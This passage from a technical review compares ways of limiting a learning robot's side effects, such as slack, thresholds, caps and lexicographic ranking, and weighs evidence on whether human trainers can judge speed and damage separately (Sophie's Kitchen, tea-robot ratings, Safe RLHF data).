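with the probabilities adding up to 1. When δ is 4, the answer is to take route 2 every time. In a larger problem, the unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. Expected costs are still simple sums of these numbers, so standard linear programming can find the best policy.

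When δ is 1.5, the solution is for the robot to take route 2 with probability 0.375 and route 1 otherwise, which averages exactly 11.5 steps. A slack too small to allow the detour on every trip can therefore still allow it on some. Miura and colleagues show that randomised policies like this can be better than any fixed one, and Pineda and colleagues had already shown that finding the best fixed policy is computationally hard. But a household might find it odd that its robot spares the rug on three trips in eight, chosen at random. The slack also now limits only the average delay, so on some trips the robot takes all four extra steps.

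Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of using slack in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. In two box-pushing rooms, of four and eight squares, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which cost 5, the same as its total slack. The robot wrapped the box when the slack applied to the whole policy. When the slack was divided among the states, it couldn't do so even with a perfect model of the side effects, because no single state's share was close to 5.

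The difference was just as large in rooms of 15 by 15 squares. With a divided slack of 15%, 20% or 25% of the task's value, the robot dirtied the rug in about 97% of 10,000 simulated runs, the same as a robot that ignored side effects. With a single slack of 20% or 25%, it never dirtied the rug, and at 15% the planner found no policy that met all the requirements. In a driving task, a car with a divided slack splashed through puddles on every run, while one with a single slack did so on about 1 run in 2,000. Srivastava and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which favours their own method because it made the divided allowance only 1% of the slack. The failure with a perfect model is still hard to dismiss.

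The earlier driving experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues used the same formula with a discount factor of 0.95. Driving slowly cost 1 more per move than driving fast. At that discount factor, extra costs of 1 per move can't add up to more than 20, so the estimated slack was always below 20. The allowance for each state was therefore always below 1, and the formula, applied strictly, would never have let the car slow down for a puddle. The reduction in splashing they report must have come from steering around the puddles at no extra cost, or from a looser rule than the published one.

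The repair takes more computation. A simulated search-and-rescue task on a 5-by-5 grid had up to about 89 million possible situations, and Miura and colleagues' straightforward linear program solved none of the test problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. Their other algorithm looks only at situations that a good policy might reach. It found the best policy for most of the problems after generating a few thousand situations. As the researchers increased the slack, its policies gradually took longer but used less fuel, whereas the older method jumped from one compromise to another.

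Checking each action separately still has an advantage when an agent has to learn by trial and error. In Rietz and colleagues' method, the designer sets the allowance for each state directly. The agent learns its most important task first, identifies which actions are good enough for that task in each state, and then learns the next task using only those actions. It respects the ranking while it is still learning, which a limit on the average cost of a finished policy can't ensure. For the rug, though, the designer would need to know where the detours begin, because the allowance would have to be at least 2.22 at the fork and much lower elsewhere.

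### Thresholds instead of slack

With slack, the designer specifies how much worse than the best possible result she will accept. She can instead set a threshold, which is a result she considers good enough. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) compare asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time with asking to arrive within 30 minutes. Given a threshold, the agent improves the first objective until it reaches that level, treats anything better as equally good, and then improves the second.

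With a threshold of 14 steps, all three routes past the rug are equally good for the task, and the robot takes route 2 because it is the only clean one. A slack of 4 has the same effect in this room. With the same threshold in a larger room, where the fastest route takes 20 steps, the robot can't meet the threshold, so it drives as fast as it can and ignores the rug. In a smaller room, where the fastest route takes 6 steps, the threshold allows up to 8 extra steps to avoid a mark. A threshold suits a designer with a real deadline, while slack is better if the designer doesn't know in advance how fast the robot can go.

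The best-known learning algorithm for this ordering is thresholded Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The thresholded version estimates the return for each objective, keeps the actions whose estimate for the first objective reaches the threshold, and picks the one with the highest estimate for the second. It works in some tasks, but Tercan and Prabhu describe two common kinds of task in which it fails.

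In the first case, which other researchers had already identified, the first objective accumulates along the way, as the number of steps does. The algorithm's estimates cover only the steps still to come, not those the robot has already taken. After ten steps of route 2, with four left, the robot compares those four steps with a threshold of 14 and appears to have ten to spare. Because the same threshold applies at every point on the route, the robot might wander for a long time to avoid trivial side effects and finish far over its limit.

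In the second kind, the first objective is to reach a goal, and the second gives the agent no reason to hurry. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box and nothing before that, with a threshold of 1. If later rewards are discounted, every action before the final push has an estimate below 1, so the robot concentrates on the task and ignores the rug until the last step. Without discounting, every action that leaves delivery possible has an estimate of 1, including standing still. The robot can then keep the rug clean by putting off delivery forever, the same failure seen in agents whose only signal was a penalty.

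Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly. At each stage of training, their algorithm calculates, for each objective, the direction in which a small change to the policy would improve it most. The algorithm follows the task's direction until performance on the task reaches its threshold. It then follows the direction for side effects, but bends it towards the task's direction whenever the two conflict, so that the change shouldn't undo progress on the task. An adjustable angle controls how cautious the algorithm is.

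Tercan and Prabhu tested the algorithm on mazes with penalty squares, in the two settings where thresholded Q-learning fails. When avoiding the squares came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding the squares second, which is closer to the case of the rug, only 4 of 10 did. These results show that the failures aren't inherent in thresholds, but an algorithm that fails in more than half its training runs on a small maze isn't ready for a house. They expect a more stable training method to help.

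### What the convergence proofs cover

Skalse and colleagues offer stronger guarantees for a stricter kind of ranking. One of their algorithms keeps a separate table of estimated returns for each objective. In each state, it finds the actions within a small tolerance τ of the best for the first objective, then picks the best of these for the second. When it updates the second table, it considers only next actions that meet the same tolerance for the first objective. The second table's estimates of side effects are therefore based on the actions available under the ranking, not on every detour the robot could take.

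They prove that this algorithm converges to a policy that is optimal under the ranking if five conditions hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either later rewards count for less or every policy eventually finishes.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its updates shrink at a suitable rate.
- The tolerance is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions in the same state.

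The last condition is hard to meet because the designer generally can't know the gaps beforehand. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if the tolerance is larger, the loss on the first objective is eventually at most τ / (1 − γ), or 20τ when γ is 0.95.

The convergence proof is reassuring about the algorithm but helps little with the rug. A tolerance smaller than every gap permits no detour, so a robot that puts the task first will always take route 1. Tercan and Prabhu make the same criticism more generally, saying that the guarantee avoids the problems of slack by allowing almost none. The guarantee is more useful to a designer who ranks side effects first, or whose robot can do the task equally well in many ways.

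A second family of algorithms, which works with neural networks, improves the second objective while holding the first close to the best value it has reached. Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge whenever the underlying training method would converge with a single objective. In randomly generated problems, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives, which would help a designer who wanted to rank rugs, lamps and doorways separately.

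### Capping side effects

A designer can also leave the task reward as the only thing to maximise and put a limit on side effects. If J_R is the expected task return of a policy and J_C is its expected total side-effect penalty, the robot's problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ c

where c is the cap. The learning algorithm that Chirra and colleagues combined with safe and unsafe labels works within a cap of this kind.

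Algorithms commonly enforce a limit with a multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price on side effects. Skalse and colleagues use one to stop the first objective from slipping while they improve the second, and the same procedure works for a cap:

1. Start with λ at zero.
2. Run the current policy and estimate its expected side effects, J_C.
3. Adjust the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C − c)), where α is a step size.
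5. Return to step 2.

The penalty λ rises while side effects are above the cap and falls while they are below it, but never becomes negative. Suppose the trainer will tolerate a dirty rug on one trip in four. Each dirty rug counts as 1, so the cap c is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α be 1.2 and let the robot switch to the best route for the current λ in every round, before it measures the side effects. Route 1 saves 4 steps, so the robot takes it whenever λ is less than 4.

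| Round | λ | Route | Dirty rugs | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 2 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |

From round 6 on, the same four weights repeat, and the robot dirties the rug in exactly one round in four. The robot optimises a weighted sum in each round, but the algorithm finds the weight, and the designer only has to say how many dirty rugs are acceptable. With the same cap, the weight would settle around 10 in a room where crossing the rug saved 10 steps.

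The table also shows two weaknesses. First, the robot dirties the rug five times before the penalty is high enough to change its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues warn that their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning either. Second, the cap holds only on average over the rounds. If the designer stopped training after round 8 and kept the latest policy, the robot would cross the rug every time. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which smooths out the jumps, but their estimates of J_C are noisy.

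Slack limits the loss on the task, while a cap limits side effects. A slack of 4 guarantees that the robot loses no more than 4 steps on average, however much damage remains. A cap of zero guarantees a clean rug if the learned penalty is right, even if the clean route takes 100 steps. But if a rug covers the whole floor, no policy can meet that cap and still deliver the box, so a designer who caps side effects has to know what level is achievable. Slack avoids this problem, which Miura and colleagues count as an advantage. They prove that a ranked problem always has a best policy that finishes the task, provided that some policy can finish it and never finishing has infinite cost.

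Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that a designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe that is. They compared their ranking algorithms, with safety ranked first, against three methods that impose various kinds of limits. In a grid with unsafe squares, two of the ranking algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the other methods. The third of those methods was the safest but earned no reward. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every method had about as many collisions as a car driving at random, but the ranking algorithms learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, though it might be better for a car that hasn't learned to avoid collisions to stop.

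### Side effects that depend on what came before

Srivastava and colleagues combine both kinds of limit, with one slack for the task and a separate cap for each category of side effect. Their method also handles some cases that a penalty for single actions can't represent. In one of their box-pushing tasks, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug was a mild side effect and dirtying more was severe, so the harm of each push depended on earlier pushes.

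The robot tracks this with a finite-state controller, a simple memory that is always in one of a few internal states. After each action, the controller moves to a new internal state based on what just happened, such as a push over the rug. Its internal state at the end of the run indicates whether the side effects were absent, mild or severe. The researchers trained an eight-state controller on 75 labelled runs, and it correctly classified about 91% of 305 new runs. The robot then planned over combinations of its own situation and the controller's internal state. With both caps at zero and a slack of 20%, it caused no side effects in simulation, while a robot that divided its slack among states caused severe ones in about 95% of runs.

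The designer still has to choose which features the controller monitors, and the controller's memory covers only one run at a time. To account for a track worn into the rug over twenty trips, the controller would need memory that carried over between trips.

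## Whether people can keep the two judgements apart

A slack or a cap limits how much a wrong side-effect penalty can distort the robot's behaviour, but neither corrects the penalty. If a trainer's impatience affects her answers about damage, the robot will still use its slack to avoid a harmless doorway. Researchers who collect side-effect feedback separately have mostly tested their methods with simulated people, who never get impatient. The most relevant evidence about real people comes from a cake-baking game, a tea-making robot, and paid workers who compare chatbot answers.

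### One slider with several uses

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) used the cake-baking game Sophie's Kitchen to find out what people try to express through a single reward signal. The virtual cook has to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put it in the oven. It acts almost at random at first and improves by Q-learning. The 18 players could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also attach a reward to a particular object. Players were told that both kinds of reward were feedback and that they couldn't tell the cook what to do.

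Most players still tried to tell the cook what to do next. Thomaz found that 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which made no sense as praise for anything the cook had done. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the last object the cook had used. Several said in interviews that they had meant these rewards as hints about the next step.

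Players may also have used the slider for encouragement. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, well before the cook was behaving correctly. Some told Thomaz that they thought positive feedback would work better. The game's records can't show whether a particular reward was encouragement or a generous rating.

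So clear instructions didn't keep people to the intended use. But players did learn from how the cook responded, and many stopped using object rewards once they noticed that the algorithm treated them exactly like general ones. A trainer with a button for reporting damage might learn the wrong lesson in the same way. If she presses it because the robot is slow, the robot will start avoiding whatever it was doing at the time, and she may conclude that the button works for complaints about speed.

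### What separate buttons changed

Thomaz then gave players a separate way to send hints, in an experiment also reported in Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Players sent a hint by right-clicking on an object, which drew a yellow square around it. The cook waited 1.5 seconds for a hint before each action, and if it got one, it chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Players still sent rewards by dragging the mouse.

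Ordinary players with the guidance button needed 48.8% fewer trials and 54.9% fewer actions (an average of 368, compared with 816) to teach the task than players without it. They also had 37.5% fewer failed trials. But the button both took hints out of the reward signal and gave the cook information that the earlier algorithm couldn't use.

Another of Thomaz's tests suggests that the information in the hints mattered a great deal. She trained 20 cooks herself on a shortened version of the task, half of them with the guidance button, and followed the same rule for giving rewards in both conditions. The button still reduced the number of actions by 39%. Since she wasn't mixing hints into her rewards in either condition, the reduction must have come from the hints she gave with the button. Ordinary players may also have gained from keeping hints out of their rewards, but these experiments don't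 show how much.

More direct evidence comes from a later study by Thomaz and Breazeal, which gave people a button for encouragement. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues report in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that the button made people less likely to use the evaluation channel for encouragement. The remaining feedback was closer to what the algorithm assumed, and the algorithm learned better. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of that study, letting players reward the robot directly evened out the numbers of positive and negative rewards.

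Neither button concerned side effects, so this evidence is only an imperfect analogy. A hint is about the next action and a rating is about the last one, whereas a single action can both delay the task and cause damage. People may find it harder to separate two complaints that arise together.

Even so, the encouragement result suggests that the designer could take the simple precaution of adding a button for complaints about speed. Without one, an impatient trainer can complain only through the damage button. The robot wouldn't strictly need the complaints about speed, because the task reward already penalizes slowness. But if it ignored them, the trainer might notice, as the players in Sophie's Kitchen did, and go back to using the damage button.

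The wording of instructions also affects how useful people's answers are. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 people to judge recorded moves in the video game Pac-Man, using one button for correct actions and another for bad ones. On one board, a program trained with their feedback averaged 413 points, compared with 354 for a program with no teacher. Thirteen of them were then told that the program would take silence as approval, and judged a mirror image of the same moves. The program trained with this feedback averaged only 371. The other 13 were told that silence would count against the program, and their feedback remained about as useful as before. A designer therefore can't assume that people will give equivalent answers to "Did that do any harm?" and "Press this if something goes wrong."

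### Judging progress alone

In a more recent experiment, described in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed people five recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated how much of the task was complete, and another group of 18 rated the robot's overall performance, both from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings at the end of each recording.

| What happened | Progress | Overall score |
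|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Robot dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Robot stirred without the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Robot never picked up the stirrer | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Robot dropped the cup at the start and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The second recording comes closest to showing a side effect, because the robot handled the cup roughly but still made the tea. Its overall score was about a third lower than the perfect run's, but its progress rating was almost the same. People asked only about progress seem to have ignored the rough handling.

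In the last recording, the robot lost the cup, yet people gave it 91 overall because their scores rose again when its later movements went well. An overall score can therefore reflect what the robot has just done, whereas single-channel learning often assumes that it reflects a considered judgement of the whole run.

Subtracting the overall rating from the progress rating would not isolate side effects, because the difference could also reflect wasted time. Yu and colleagues define progress so that it ideally depends only on how much of the task is complete, not on how the robot got there. The robot that went back for the stirrer wasted time, yet its progress rating ended up slightly above that of the perfect run. Similarly, a box delivered by any of the three routes would be fully delivered, so a low overall score could mean that the trainer minded the delay, the rug or both. To separate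 these, the robot would have to ask about speed or damage directly.

Progress ratings also varied less between people than overall scores did in every recording with a mistake. The standard deviation averaged 15.6 for progress and 28.3 for overall scores in the failed run, and 16.1 and 22.5 for the dropped cup. The differences were smaller for the two recordings with stirrer problems, and the statistical evidence for them was weak.

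In that experiment, each person gave only one kind of rating, so nobody had to keep two judgements apart. Yu and colleagues collected both ratings from the same people in another study, which they ran to test whether progress ratings also work for demonstrations that non-experts provide themselves. They recruited 40 passers-by in a university building. Each person steered a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream, then watched a replay that stopped ten times and gave both ratings at each stop, in random order. The two ratings remained clearly different. Progress ratings had an average correlation of 0.83 with a reward function learned from the demonstrations, compared with 0.19 for overall scores, and progress ratings again varied less between people.

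This is good evidence that one person can give different answers to two questions about the same behaviour. But an experimenter explained both ratings in detail beforehand and briefly repeated the explanation at every stop, which is more help than most households could offer. People were also rating their own driving, and they may be less patient with a slow robot than with themselves.

### Agreement and accuracy

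*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared separate and combined judgements of chatbot answers on a larger scale. Paid workers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two as independent. The researchers also collected a single overall preference for answers from the first round of the project.

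Workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave a single judgement combining the two. Dai and colleagues also inspected a tenth of the work, and approved at least 90% of it when workers judged the two qualities separately but less than 80% when they judged them together. They attribute the difference to workers' confusion about how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

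Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, and each worker gets it right with probability p, independently of the others. Two workers agree if they are both right or both wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 69.00% would then mean that workers are right about 81% of the time, and 61.65% would mean about 74%. But the formula also gives 69.00% if workers are right only 19% of the time, because two workers who make the same mistake also agree. If every trainer counted a slow route as harmful, they would agree perfectly about damage but be wrong about route 2.

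Conversely, people can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two trainers would accept six extra steps to keep the rug clean, and three others would accept only two. If asked whether route 1 or route 2 is better overall, the first two choose route 2 and the others choose route 1, so only four of the ten possible pairs of trainers agree. If asked separately which route is faster and which is cleaner, all five give the same answers, because these questions leave out the trade-off, which is the only thing the trainers disagree about. The designer still has to settle the trade-off by choosing a weight, a slack or a cap.

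Judgements about harm alone can also differ for legitimate reasons. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people with more exposure to online toxicity tended to rate content as more harmful, while people who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings. These traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation. Ratings sometimes also vary because people are careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A trainer who wasn't watching the rug may answer a question about it just as arbitrarily, so a separate channel should let her say that she doesn't know.

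*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later and much larger dataset from the same research group, contains 166,800 preference comparisons. For the same pairs of answers, annotators chose the more helpful answer and the more harmless one separately, and also made a single overall choice by weighing the two qualities themselves. Researchers can therefore check how often the overall preference follows helpfulness when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

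Ji and colleagues also trained chatbots on each kind of data, and those trained on separate judgements generally improved more. But the training method changed along with the data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separate questions contributed. The dataset also doesn't measure human judgement alone, because the 28 annotators worked with an AI model, which the researchers credit with making the labels more consistent. Getting the same AI advice can make annotators agree without making them more accurate.

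### When one judgement leaks into another

A person's overall impression of something can influence her ratings of its specific qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A trainer annoyed by a slow robot might report damage that didn't happen, and a trainer pleased with a fast one might overlook a dirty rug. Either mistake would put wrong information into the side-effect penalty, even if the trainer tried to answer sincerely.

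*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes halo effects as well documented in assessments of employees, and demonstrates a similar effect in language models. The researchers asked a language model to evaluate business models, and added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed one of them. A famous backer shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the endorsement had nothing to do with the quality of the business. This suggests that a designer can't avoid halo effects just by having a language model judge side effects, though it doesn't show how strongly impatience would affect a human trainer's answers about a rug.

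Halo effects are hard to detect in ordinary preference data. If people's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness rise and fall together, one rating may be influencing the other, or some answers may be better in both ways. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, which they attribute to the overlap between the two categories. If every slow route in a house crosses a rug, even a perfectly careful trainer will always complain about speed and damage together. To detect a halo effect, researchers need runs in which speed and damage vary independently.

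### The cost of a second question

Separate judgements take more work. A prompt with six answers gives 15 pairs, so Dai and colleagues' scheme requires 30 comparisons instead of 15, plus a safety label for each answer. The extra work is harder to estimate for a household robot. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in time or reported workload between progress ratings and overall scores, but each participant gave only one of the two. The passers-by had to give 20 ratings for a single demonstration.

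If greater accuracy were the only benefit of separate judgements, it might be better to ask more people for their overall preference instead. If workers' errors are independent, the 61.65% agreement on overall preferences corresponds to an accuracy of 74%. Taking the majority view of three workers would raise this to 83%, slightly more than the estimated 81% for one worker's separate judgement of helpfulness. This would take three judgements instead of two, but the workers wouldn't need to learn a second set of guidelines.

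A better reason to ask a second question is that one honest answer about damage can identify what the person disapproves of, which no number of overall disapprovals of route 3 could do. The robot also doesn't have to cross the rug again to get that answer. The second question is therefore most useful when the robot can't easily try other routes, or when trying them could destroy something irreplaceable.

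A designer could save the trainer effort by asking her about damage only after she disapproves of a run. If she disapproves of one run in five, she gives 1.2 responses per run on average instead of 2. But this misses damage on runs she approved of because they were fast, and she answers the question about damage when she is most likely to be annoyed.

### A test with a real robot

To measure leakage, researchers could show people a robot pushing a box and vary its speed and the damage it does independently. Routes 1, 2 and 3 provide three of the four combinations, and rolling up the rug on route 1 provides the fourth, a run both fast and clean. Each participant would lose 10 cents of a bonus for every step the robot took. Half would also lose 60 cents whenever the rug got dirty, so keeping it clean would be worth six extra steps to them. The researchers would then know what each person had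 reason to object to, and could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

One group would have a single approval button, another would answer only a question about damage, and a third would answer questions about both speed and damage. The main result would be

leakage = P(reports damage | slow, clean) − P(reports damage | fast, clean)

A trainer who keeps the two judgements apart has a leakage of zero. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether speed affects people's answers about damage less when they can also complain about speed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false reports from 5% to 15%, the researchers would need about 140 people for each run they compare. They could also test whether the reverse happens, with a dirty rug lowering people's ratings of a fast robot's speed.

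The robot would then need to learn from the answers over several rounds, because people change how they use a button once they see what it does. Each group should get the same number of minutes, rather than the same number of questions, so that the comparison includes the extra work. The final measure would be how often the robot ended up on the best route for its trainer, which is route 2 for those who lost money over a dirty rug and route 1 for the rest. This would also show how much leakage is tolerable, since a penalty learned from many answers can still be accurate enough when some reports are false.

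## Whether ranking or capping works better than a weighted sum

Suppose the trainer has answered carefully and the robot has learned an accurate side-effect penalty, 5 for a dirty rug and 0 for a clean one. The designer still has to combine it with the task reward. In a sum with weight w on the penalty, route 1 scores −10 − 5w and route 2 scores −14, so the robot takes the clean route if w is above 0.8 and the dirty one if it is below. In this room, a weight can produce either route, so the designer doesn't need a ranking or a cap to get the one she wants.

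### Policies that no weight selects

If the household instead caps dirty-rug trips at half of the total, the best policy takes each route half the time and averages 12 steps. No weight makes this policy the only best one. With a weight below 0.8 the robot always crosses the rug, and with a weight above 0.8 it never does. At exactly 0.8, both routes and every mixture of them score −14, so the robot has no reason to prefer an even split to crossing every time.

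A weighted sum can also fail to select a single route that a cap would select. For example, a fourth route might take 13 steps and dirty only a corner of the rug, for a penalty of 2.5. It beats route 1 only if w is more than 1.2 and route 2 only if w is less than 0.4, so no value of w makes it the best. A designer who capped the penalty at 2.5 on every trip would choose it. If she capped only the average penalty, splitting trips evenly between routes 1 and 2 would be better, because it has the same average penalty and takes one step fewer on average.

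The robot needs a random mixture partly because the example has only one room. Suppose it works equally often in a second room, where the clean route takes 10 extra steps. To dirty the rug on half of its trips with the fewest extra steps, it should cross the rug in the second room and go around it in the first, and any weight between 0.8 and 2 makes it do that. With many rooms and detours of many lengths, some weight will come close to meeting almost any cap. The designer still has to find that weight, which she can do with the adjustable multiplier described earlier.

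### Whether a single reward can express every goal

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can order all policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Such a reward therefore can't replace a strict ranking of the rewards or a cap, except in degenerate cases such as a cap that every policy already meets.

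A cap fails this test, as the rug example shows. A designer who lets the robot dirty the rug on at most half of its trips wants it to cross more often up to that limit, because crossing saves steps, and less often beyond it. A weighted sum can't represent this preference because it changes at a constant rate as the share of crossings grows, while her preference rises and then falls.

The test is demanding because the reward has to agree with the designer about every pair of policies, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. They require the full order because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly. This reason is much weaker in a room with three routes than in a cluttered house.

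Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that reward can express many tasks but not all. The reason can be unrelated to side effects. For instance, a household might not mind which side of the furniture the robot passes, as long as it picks the same side in both rooms. A reward that makes "always left" and "always right" equally good has to make both sides equally good in each room, so it also accepts a robot that switches. The problem goes away if the robot's description of the world includes the side it took earlier.

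Defenders of a single reward reply that a cap may not be a coherent goal in the first place. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a single reward can express. They need five conditions, four of which are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. One of these, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a cap violates it, and the same thing happens with the rug if C is route 2:

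| Policy | Dirty rugs | Average steps | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routes 1 and 2 equally often | 50% | 12 | yes |
| B: always route 1 | 100% | 10 | no |
| Coin toss between A and route 2 | 25% | 13 | yes |
| Coin toss between B and route 2 | 50% | 12 | yes |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the cap. When she mixes each with route 2, both mixtures meet the cap, and she prefers the one with B because it is faster.

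A household could have a sensible reason for this reversal, such as a cleaner who has time for only a few stains a week. A defender of single rewards would then say that the cap roughly substitutes for the real harm from stains, which rises steeply once there are more than the cleaner can handle. If the robot kept count of the week's stains, its reward could include that harm directly, without a cap.

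Strict rankings violate fewer of the axioms than caps do. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by the mathematician Melvin Hausner and shows that a ranking gives up only continuity. Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Without it, the agent can treat an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. A ranked problem still has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point under the usual discounting assumption, while a capped problem may not have one.

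The drawback of a strict ranking is that it allows no trade-offs. A robot that puts the rug first would walk a thousand extra steps to lower the chance of a speck by one in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that rankings suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Slack allows trade-offs again, but, like a cap, it can require random mixtures, so the result about strict rankings no longer applies.

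Researchers disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that general methods for maximising it are preferable to methods designed specifically for several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who relies on a single reward has to exclude goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Saisubramanian and colleagues objected to adding up steps and cleaning for much the same reason. However, a trainer who would accept six extra steps to spare the rug, but not seven, has already put steps and cleaning on a common scale.

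### What a sum hides during training

Even if the policy that maximizes a weighted sum is the right one, an agent may have trouble learning it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the box and loses 1 for dirtying the rug, and the weight is 1. A robot that delivers the box but dirties the rug scores 0, the same as a robot that never moves, so the learning algorithm can't use the score to distinguish useful but careless work from no work.

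Language-model developers run into a similar problem with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the formula given earlier to compare several attempts at the same job. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding several rewards together first can hide whether an attempt earned one reward or both. With two attempts and two rewards that are each worth 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 if one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward. It gives the same advantages if the better attempt earns both rewards, because it divides by the standard deviation. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding, as RLVP does, and gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch.

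Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on calling software tools, mathematics and programming. In the tool-calling test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they only removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the required format. In mathematics, GDPO kept more answers within a length limit on every benchmark and was usually more accurate, though GRPO was slightly ahead in a few cases. Other work with several rewards has also used GDPO. For example, *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to train a model that turns written music into programs.

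These experiments compare two ways of adding rewards, so they say nothing directly about caps. Separate normalisation also doesn't reliably distinguish careless work from no work. If a share p of attempts succeed, delivering the box raises an attempt's normalised score by

1 / √(p(1 − p))

and avoiding damage raises it by the same formula, with p replaced by the share of attempts that do damage. The two gains are equal if both shares are 50%, which is why a dirty delivery tied with doing nothing in the earlier example of four attempts.

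When the shares differ, the tie breaks in a direction the designer didn't choose. Early in training, the robot might deliver the box in 10% of attempts and dirty the rug in 50%. Delivery is then worth 3.33 and a clean rug 2, so a dirty delivery beats doing nothing. If the robot later delivers the box in 50% of attempts and dirties the rug in 10%, the values swap and doing nothing beats a dirty delivery. Separate normalisation therefore acts as a weight that changes as the agent learns. A designer can multiply the normalised scores by her own weights, but the relative value of the two goals will still change during training.

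### A cap against seven fixed weights

The best-known direct comparison between a cap and fixed weights is in the Safe RLHF experiments by Dai and colleagues, in which paid workers judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers separately. The 2023 experiments used Alpaca-7B, a small model far behind current ones, but they isolate the question unusually well.

Dai and colleagues trained two scoring models, a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the workers' safe or unsafe labels. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so a positive cost meant a harmful answer. The researchers then trained the chatbot to maximise its average reward, with an adjustable multiplier to keep its average cost below a threshold.

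They repeated the process three times, collecting new judgements in each round and, from the second round on, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers to the test prompts that workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The chatbot's Elo rating, calculated from human evaluators' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains reflect the new data as well as the cap.

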